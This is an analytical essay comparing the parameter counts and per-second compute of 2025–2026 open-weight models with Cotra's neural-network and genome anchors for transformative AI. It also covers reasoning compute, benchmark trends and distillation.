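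In July 2025, Moonshot AI released *Kimi-K2* (2025), a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters. That December, Mistral AI announced Mistral Large 3, also a mixture-of-experts model, which has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token (*Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). A year after K2, Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* listed 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* said K3 would probably be the largest known open-weight model.

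The table also includes V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026), Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI, 2026), and Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo (Shivam, 2026, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). The last column assumes two operations per active parameter for each token and four tokens per subjective second.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Times fewer than 3e14 | Times more than 7.5e8 | FLOP per subjective second |
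|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | 440 | 900 | 3.3e11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 110 | 3,700 | 8.3e11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion for output | 540 | 740 | 1.3e11 |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 290 | 1,400 | 4.2e11 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 270 | 1,500 | 4.4e11 |

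If the largest open model kept growing 2.8-fold every year, as it did between K2 and K3, it would reach 3e14 parameters in early 2031. But not all developers are making their models bigger. DeepSeek is retiring its 1.6-trillion-parameter flagship, V4-Pro, in favour of V4.1-Flash, which has a third as many parameters. DeepSeek says the smaller model did better in tests by several parties, but a September 2026 review on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR points out that the company has not published the data. The early outside evidence that Franzen (2026) cites in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* suggests that V4.1-Flash performs well for its price, but not that it has a clear lead in ability.

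Models of the same size can also differ in ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. K3.1 Pro scored 61% on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, up from K3's 56%. Mistral spent three weeks training Large 4 further before releasing its weights, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

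Figures for closed models, such as the 1.7 trillion parameters that Jolicoeur-Martineau lists for Grok 4, are best treated as estimates. Probably no closed model has close to 3e14 parameters. K3.1 Pro's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. At the same precision, 3e14 parameters would take up 150 terabytes, which the developer would have to keep in fast memory to serve customers. This evidence is indirect, and a closed model could well be several times larger than K3.

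### Mistral Large 4 as an example

The comparison for Mistral Large 4 takes three lines:

3e14 ÷ 1.05e12 ≈ 290

1.05e12 ÷ 7.5e8 = 1,400

2 operations × 5.2e10 active parameters × 4 tokens = 4.2e11 FLOP per subjective second

(Mistral's October documentation gave 49 billion active parameters, as Exame reported in *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). That figure gives 3.9e11 FLOP, so the difference doesn't matter here.)

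Large 4 uses about 24,000 times less computation than the 1e16 FLOP per second that both hypotheses assume, and about 25 times less than the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range for the human brain. Among the animals in Cotra's report, it is closest to the mouse, whose brain has about 1e12 synapses and performs about 1e12 FLOP per second. Large 4 has about one parameter for each of those synapses and does a little under half as much computation.

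Cotra's ratio of computation to parameters has held up better than her estimate of the computation itself. She assumed about 30 operations per parameter per subjective second. Large 4 performs 8 per active parameter, while the compact-model reading of the genome anchor needs 13 million per parameter. Large language models are still built in roughly the way the neural network hypothesis assumed, but at a much smaller scale.

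### Total or active parameters?

Large 4 uses about one in 20 of its parameters for each token, so which estimate it is closer to depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. Its total parameter count is closer to the neural network estimate, at 2.5 orders of magnitude below it and 3.1 above the genome estimate. Its active parameter count is closer to the genome estimate, at 1.8 orders of magnitude above it and 3.8 below the neural network estimate.

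Each hypothesis is best compared with a different parameter count. Cotra derived 3e14 from the amount of arithmetic a model does, and only the active parameters take part in that arithmetic. This estimate is about 5,800 times Large 4's active parameter count. The genome figure measures how much learned information a model stores, and inactive parameters store information too. Large 4's total parameter count is 1,400 times the genome figure, compared with 70 times if only active parameters are counted.

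Mixture-of-experts designs also weaken the link between a model's parameter count and the computation needed to run it. Averaged over all its parameters, Large 4 performs only 0.4 operations per parameter per subjective second. If it were enlarged to 3e14 parameters with the same proportion active, it would use about 1.2e14 FLOP per subjective second, some 80 times less than Cotra's estimate, so a model with that many parameters could still be far smaller than the neural network hypothesis describes. To use 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, it would need about 2.5e16 parameters.

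Even the active parameter count can vary within a model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. For a job that mostly involves reading, such as searching a large body of code, it needs close to half the compute that the table's figure implies.

### Long reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users may see little or none of it. This makes it harder to define a subjective second.

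When a model reasons before answering, its computation per second depends on whether we count the time a person would spend thinking. Suppose Large 4 writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 100-token answer, which a person would take 25 seconds to say aloud at four tokens a second. Spread over those 25 seconds, the model's computation is about 4e13 FLOP per second, a hundred times the figure in the table. If the person would also have thought about the question for 42 minutes before speaking, the reasoning also proceeds at four tokens a second, and the computation is still about 4e11 FLOP per second.

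One way around this is to divide the computation a model spends on a whole task by the time a person would need for it. *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, eTeknix's reprint of Amazon's announcement, gives enough information for a rough upper limit on that computation. On a software engineering test that Amazon calls AI SWE, Ergo costs an average of $1.41 per task. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens that the model reads and $3 per million that it writes. If the whole $1.41 were spent on reading new text, Ergo would process 1.4 million tokens, which takes about 1.6e17 FLOP. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s would do as much computation in about two and a half minutes.

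Amazon's announcement doesn't give the time a person would need for these tasks. If the average is an hour, Ergo uses at most about 4e13 FLOP per subjective second. That is a hundred times higher than the figure based on reading speed, but still more than 200 times below 1e16. If the average is ten minutes, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 40. The calculation leaves out some of the arithmetic models do to relate distant parts of a long text, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

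Like the looped models, a reasoning model uses the same parameters over and over, but this doesn't make it a genome-like model. On an hour-long task, it performs at most about 800 operations per active parameter per second, which is within the range Cotra derived for ordinary networks.

### What today's systems can and cannot do

AI systems have improved quickly on tests of long or difficult work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, completed half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour. The corresponding length was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested in 2026, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has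 fallen!* (2026) reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of the set.

Kwa, a main author on the original study, writes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that METR's time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success, not how long the AI can work independently. The error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for recent models.

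Current systems still fail often, which limits their use in many jobs. In Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with other models, reprinted by IT之家, the best score on a test of legal work was 24%, and no listed model scored above 44% on Agents' Last Exam, a broad test for agents. Models also give wrong answers when they should admit that they don't know. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that an October revision of V4.1-Flash answered 43% of the questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, among the best results for an open model, but ranked near the bottom for reliability.

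Most of the strongest results come from closed models of unknown size, so they can't be matched directly to the parameter counts above. K3.1 Pro, whose size is known, gives some idea of how close models of known size come to these results. In Moonshot's own comparisons, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a science version of that test, K3.1 Pro scored 38% and Astra scored 68%. In Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall.

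A model that runs on about 8e11 FLOP per subjective second can match the leading systems at some kinds of professional work but is well behind them at others. Nobody outside the companies that build these systems knows how much of the difference comes from model size.

### Is a brain's worth of computation unnecessary?

These results are a good reason to doubt the figure of 1e16. If a model that uses about as much computation as a mouse brain can write software and solve hard mathematics problems, Cotra's central estimate starts to look much too high. After the language models of 2022, even people who thought the neural network anchors had some predictive value were already questioning whether a transformative model needed that much computation.

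One reply is that no system is yet agreed to be transformative. Economic growth has not risen tenfold, and Cotra's estimate was for a transformative model, not one that could only pass difficult tests. A model might write excellent code on 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, but replacing the person who decides what code to write might still take far more compute.

This reply is correct but gets weaker as the tests come to resemble real jobs. Cotra's virtual worker does remote work, much of which is writing software, reading documents and analysing data. If models with 1e12 FLOP can do more and more of this work, only the remaining tasks could require 1e16 FLOP.

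A better reply is that present models need far more data than people do. Someone who read four words a second without a break for 32 years would read about 4 billion words. A model trained on 10 trillion words gets 2,500 times as much text. Developers may be making up for small networks with enormous amounts of text and practice. This works for programming, where examples are plentiful and a computer can check the answers. It would work less well for a job that has to be learned from a few weeks of experience, and Cotra thought a transformative model would need to be able to learn that way.

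However, it isn't clear that more computation would provide this ability. Bees can learn from a few examples with brains far smaller than a mouse's, so some forms of efficient learning don't require a human brain's computing power. People can learn a much wider range of things this way, and perhaps that requires the extra computation. Nobody has built an ordinary network that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, so we don't know whether one would learn more like a person.

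A person who accepted Cotra's medium-horizon or long-horizon hypothesis in 2020 already expected models to become very good at short tasks well before they were transformative, so high scores on short tasks shouldn't change that person's mind. It would be more informative if models that had learned short tasks could then do long ones with little extra training. METR's results look somewhat like this, because the tasks that models could do grew from an hour to at least 16 hours long in little more than a year. But developers also did a lot of reinforcement learning on long tasks in that time, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro, and they don't publish enough detail to show how much of the growth came from that training.

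On balance, the evidence should lower the estimate of the computation needed to run a transformative model, though not all the way to 1e12 FLOP per subjective second. A lower estimate also reduces the neural network hypothesis's parameter count. At Cotra's ratio of 30 operations per parameter, a model that needed 1e14 FLOP per subjective second would have about 3e12 parameters. That is almost as many as Kimi K3 has in total, though K3 uses only some of its parameters at a time and runs on a hundredth of the computation. The genome anchor's parameter count would not change, but the model would do 100 times less computation per parameter, which would make its design a little less exotic.

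### Models that learn new games

In 2020, no model could learn an unfamiliar game within minutes, and Cotra counted this as evidence against the genome anchor. Such models may now exist. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system in small interactive games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, the foundation reported two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models. The gap also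 shows that the ability to learn a game depends partly on the software around the model, not only on its parameters.

The systems that now have the ability do not show that the genome anchor has passed the test it failed in 2020. They are not known to be genome-sized, and the open models closest to them in ability have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as a genome-sized model. The newer systems also appeared six years later, after training budgets had grown enormously. This is much what the neural network hypothesis predicted, since Cotra estimated that an ordinary network would need more training for this ability than anyone had paid for in 2020.

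The results are more of a problem for an assumption behind the genome anchor, Cotra's view that efficient learning would probably have to come from training with long horizons. A language model can work out a new game within a single session, while its parameters stay fixed, so its training must have given it some general ability to learn. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, that training did not include billions of episodes lasting years. But it may have included many similar games, in which case the models had less to learn than a person who had never seen one.

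A model with about 7.5e8 parameters that learned these games as well as Astra would be much better evidence for the genome anchor, particularly if its developers had not copied the skill from a larger model.

### Models near a billion parameters

Small language models are far better than they were in 2020. The smallest model Mistral AI released in December 2025 has 3 billion parameters, four times the genome figure, and works with images as well as text. In January 2025, DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1 described a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-2. This version solved 84% of the problems in a standard set of competition mathematics, compared with 75% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. On a harder exam for talented high-school students, it scored 29% and GPT-4o scored 9%.

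The small model owed much of this to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. DeepSeek used the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to write about 800,000 worked answers, then trained the small model to imitate them. The paper measures the benefit only for a model with 32 billion parameters, which got 47% on the high-school exam when trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher and 73% when trained on R1's answers instead. A smaller model would probably depend on its teacher even more, because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes gets the right answer by itself.

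Distillation transfers ways of working better than it transfers knowledge. On graduate-level science questions where random guessing would score 25%, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34% and GPT-4o scored 50%. At about 2 bits per parameter, the small model can store roughly 3 billion bits of facts, or less than 400 megabytes.

These models have about as many parameters as the genome anchor predicts, but they use far less computation than it assumes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters runs on about 1.2e10 FLOP per subjective second, almost a million times less than the hypothesis's 1e16. A model with 7.5e8 parameters would have to process nearly 7 million tokens for every second of human work to use that much. These models therefore give little support to a hypothesis that combines a genome-sized parameter count with brain-sized computation.

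Distillation also means that running an ability can take far fewer parameters than creating it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from answers that only a far larger model could produce at the time. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed networks also depended on a larger trained network. If transformative AI follows this pattern, people might eventually run it on a few billion parameters, but the training requirement and the date it arrives would still depend on the larger original model.
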